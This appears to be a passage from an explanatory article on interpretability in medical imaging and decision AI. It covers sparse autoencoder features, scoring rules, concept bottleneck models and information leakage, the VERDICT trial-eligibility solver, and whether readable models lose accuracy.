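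Colour was the only attribute the researchers could change reliably on its own, so the audit's other findings depend on the image generators. The malignant variants often had darker surrounding skin, which could mean that the classifiers responded to lighting, skin tone or both. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which, and either would be a serious fault. They also acknowledge that dermatologists can report only differences they notice and can describe, so they might miss a pattern peculiar to the network.

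### From many images to one patient

These methods capture only part of the computation. In the tissue study, the 30 features captured just over 80% of the variation in the network's numbers. The rest seems to matter little on average, since predictions hardly changed when the researchers used numbers rebuilt from the features. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of performance with only ten features. But a small remainder can still decide a borderline case, and a faint shadow on a chest film is likely to be borderline. Anthropic's trace of how a model adds 36 and 59 was also incomplete, although that task is far simpler than a diagnosis.

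The quality of the names varies widely. In *Histoscope*, a study of bowel tissue, two pathologists judged that 82% of the sets of example images they saw showed a single pattern. Results were much worse for MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest radiographs. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) extracted 16,384 features from the model and had GPT-4o describe them. They then tested whether GPT-4o could use each description to predict when the feature would be active. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) worked well, and 46% did no better than guessing. GPT-4o received only the text accompanying the radiographs, so it may have missed some features that respond to the image.

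Turning up MAIRA-2's features also changed more than intended. One report described a patchy shadow in the left lung, possibly an infection, and no fluid around the lungs. When the researchers turned up the feature for such fluid, the new report included a small amount of it, but also described the shadow as probably a partly collapsed area and only possibly an infection. Turning up a feature named for telephoning urgent results added a collapsed lung to another report. Across the features, such side effects were more common than the intended changes.

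Developers could run the switch-off test on a single film. If the answer for the man in the emergency department changes when they switch off a feature named "consolidation", that feature mattered for his film. But its name is based on other films, and on his it may be responding to fluid or a rib. If the answer stays the same, another feature may have been enough to produce it. Tests that delete a stated reason have the same problem.

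The hospital usually cannot run such a test, because the test requires the network's weights. DeGrave and colleagues could not audit several prominent dermatology systems because the developers declined to share the weights.

### Models that a clinician can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin pointed out that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must be wrong somewhere.

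The simplest readable model is a *scoring rule*. Doctors already use one, called CURB-65, to estimate how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, rapid breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. The 68-year-old man gets one point for his age, and a second if the laboratory finds raised urea. If he scores 2, a clinician can read off the two reasons, which are certain to be faithful because the score is the sum of their points. Machine learning can produce similar rules by choosing the items and points that best fit past cases.

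An *additive model* replaces the points with curves:

log-odds of death = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(lactate) + *f*₃(breathing rate) + …

Each *f* is a curve showing how much a measurement adds to the predicted log-odds at each level. If the lactate curve adds 0.9 at the patient's level and 0.2 at a normal level, returning lactate to normal lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.7, whatever the patient's other measurements are. This change cannot be worked out from a SHAP score for an opaque model, as the example of two models with the same lactate score showed.

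The restriction prevents a model from representing some patterns. In one of those two models, high lactate raised the risk only if the patient was also confused, and no sum of separate curves can reproduce that. Developers can add a term for the pair, but every such term makes the model harder to read. A readable model can also be wrong, as the asthma rule was, but doctors could at least see that rule and question it.

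Scoring rules and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or lactate, rather than inputs like the single pixels of a chest X-ray.

### Predicting the findings first

For images, developers can use a *concept bottleneck model*. A network predicts a list of named findings, such as an enlarged heart, and a second, simpler model predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. A clinician who disagrees with a finding can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

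Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built such a system with 11 findings and six possible conclusions, including pneumonia and heart failure. A radiologist drew up a table of which diseases can cause which findings. Consolidation, for example, counts only towards pneumonia and an enlarged heart only towards heart failure, while an opacity can come from either. The second stage first calculates how likely each finding would be if the patient had a given set of diseases:

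*P*(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π (1 − η)

Here λ is the chance that the finding appears without any of the diseases, η is the chance that a particular disease produces it, and Π multiplies the terms for all the diseases in the set. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into probabilities for the diseases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man has either pneumonia or heart failure, that the two are equally likely, and that his opacity fits both equally well. Let λ be 0.05 for an enlarged heart and η be 0.70 for heart failure. An enlarged heart then appears in 5% of patients with pneumonia and in 1 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 71.5% of those with heart failure. If the network classifies the heart as normal in size, the probability of pneumonia is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.285) = 77%. If the clinician looks at the film and changes the classification to "enlarged", the probability falls to 7%.

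The clinician can now see exactly how the findings led to the diagnosis, but an opaque network still produces the findings. It could report consolidation because it recognizes the portable machine's marker. This shortcut is easier to catch than one that leads directly to the diagnosis, because the clinician can look for the consolidation on the film. If the shadow is faint, though, the clinician may be no surer about the finding than about the diagnosis.

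Rafferty and colleagues' network was also weakest on consolidation, one of the most important findings for pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.87 for an enlarged heart. Two of the other "findings" that count strongly towards pneumonia, "infection" and "pneumonitis", are so close to the diagnosis that they hardly explain it.

### How hidden information leaks through

The second stage is supposed to use only what the findings mean, but it usually receives them as precise scores, which can carry extra information. Suppose the network gives an opacity a score of 0.83 on films with the marker and 0.80 on films without it. A clinician would read both scores as an opacity. But the second stage can learn that 0.83 goes with pneumonia more often, and the marker then affects the diagnosis while the screen shows only "opacity".

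Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a definition for a finding's effect on the diagnosis:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

*C* is the true finding, *Ĉ* the network's score for it and *Y* the diagnosis. Leakage occurs when the score contains more information about the diagnosis than the true finding does.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the true concepts contained no information about the answer. A standard concept bottleneck still reached high accuracy, which was only possible through leakage. When the researchers rounded the concept scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts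 take, so rounding may not always be enough. For instance, a network with many yes-or-no findings could pass on information through the combination of answers.

The amount of leakage depends heavily on the model's design. In tests on everyday images, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in one earlier design and no sign of it in its own. But a low leakage score can be misleading. One design in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and hardly used its concepts. A buyer would therefore need to know both that the concept scores carry no extra information and that the diagnosis comes from them.

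Rafferty and colleagues' system passes probabilities to its second stage, so leakage is possible. The radiologist's table probably limits this leakage, because it fixes which findings can count towards which disease.

### VERDICT and reasons that must reverse the decision

When a decision follows written rules, a program can derive it by logic. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) introduced such a system, VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial.

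1. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into separate conditions and the logic that connects them.
2. It searches the patient's record for each condition and marks the value as observed, filled in by a stated policy for missing data, or unknown.
3. A *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
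4. The solver finds the *pivotal conditions*, the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. A language model writes up the result for the clinician.

Suppose a trial of a new antibiotic accepts adults with pneumonia who have taken no antibiotics in the past two days and whose kidney function is at least 30. The man took an antibiotic yesterday, and his kidney function is 25. VERDICT would reject him and list both facts as pivotal. He would still be ineligible if only one of them changed.

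The theorem is that if all the pivotal conditions change, the decision must change. For a rejected patient, the solver searches for an imaginary patient who meets every criterion and differs from the real one in as few facts as possible. Those differences are the pivotal conditions, so a patient with all of them changed meets every criterion, and the solver must accept them. For an accepted patient, the solver searches for the nearest imaginary patient who fails at least one criterion.

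The theorem assumes that the solver works correctly, that the criteria and policies stay the same, and that nothing else about the patient changes. A number must also change enough to meet the criterion, since a kidney function of 26 would still be too low. Most importantly, the theorem applies to the conditions and values that the language model extracted, not to the patient's actual record.

Systems that let a language model make the whole decision did much worse on this property. The researchers edited patients' records so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied, then ran the systems again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. VERDICT's rate is 100%, but that figure comes from the proof and covers only the extracted facts. VERDICT could still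 fail a test that starts from an edited record if its language model misreads the record.

VERDICT, using GPT-5-mini as its language model, disagreed with the official judgement on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. In 31 of these, it handled missing information differently from the people who made the judgements. In 14, the official judgement was looser than the trial's criteria. Ten came from misreading the text, and the other four had other causes. The patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so misreadings would probably be more common in a hospital.

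A misreading produces a wrong decision with a faithful explanation. If the record states that the man stopped his antibiotics last week and the language model reads that he is still taking them, VERDICT will correctly derive from that misreading that he is ineligible. But the clinician can check the claim "took antibiotics within two days" against the record in seconds, and once the clinician corrects it, the solver will give the right answer.

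One clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems and preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 cases, with five ties. This preference mainly shows that the explanations are plausible. The better reason to value them is that each contains a fact about the patient that the decision depends on.

Diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray does not follow written rules, so a solver could not replace the classifier. A solver could handle a later step, such as checking whether a proposed antibiotic is safe given the man's allergies and kidney function.

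### Whether readable models are less accurate

Alex John London's warning against preferring understandable systems applies only if those systems are less accurate. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that understandable models sometimes perform worse, and want hospitals to weigh the trade-off case by case. But they deny that simple models must be less accurate, and cite an understandable stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods.

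Recent comparisons have had mixed results. *Beyond Explanation* (Thapa, Quest and colleagues, 2026) added a layer of named findings to existing classifiers for ovarian ultrasound and chest radiographs.

| Task | Measure | With checkable reasons | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian ultrasound, 164 test images (Thapa and colleagues) | Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Ovarian ultrasound, 644 images unlike the training data (Thapa and colleagues) | Accuracy | 74.0% | 73.0% |
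| Chest radiographs, five findings (Thapa and colleagues) | Accuracy | 57.0% | 53.7% |
| Chest radiographs, six conclusions (Rafferty and colleagues) | AUC | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Trial eligibility with GPT-5-mini (VERDICT) | F1 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

(F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system accepts ineligible patients or rejects eligible ones.)

The only clear loss of accuracy is on the first ultrasound set, where it fell by four points, although Thapa and colleagues describe it as preserved. With 164 images, that drop is six or seven patients, so chance could explain it.

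The gains are not strong evidence either. An AUC of 0.68 is low for a chest classifier, so Rafferty and colleagues may have beaten a weak baseline. Leakage can also make a concept bottleneck look as accurate as an opaque model, because the hidden information contributes to its predictions. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that accuracy can drop substantially in some designs when the second stage has to rely on the concepts alone. A comparison therefore means little unless the researchers also tested for leakage, and neither chest study in the table reports such a test.

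For measurements such as age and blood results, a readable model is probably only slightly less accurate than an opaque one, so a hospital should have a good reason before it buys an opaque one. We don't yet know whether this is also true for chest films. The hospital could find out for its own patients by running a concept bottleneck and the best available opaque classifier on the same few hundred films, including some with faint shadows like the man's.
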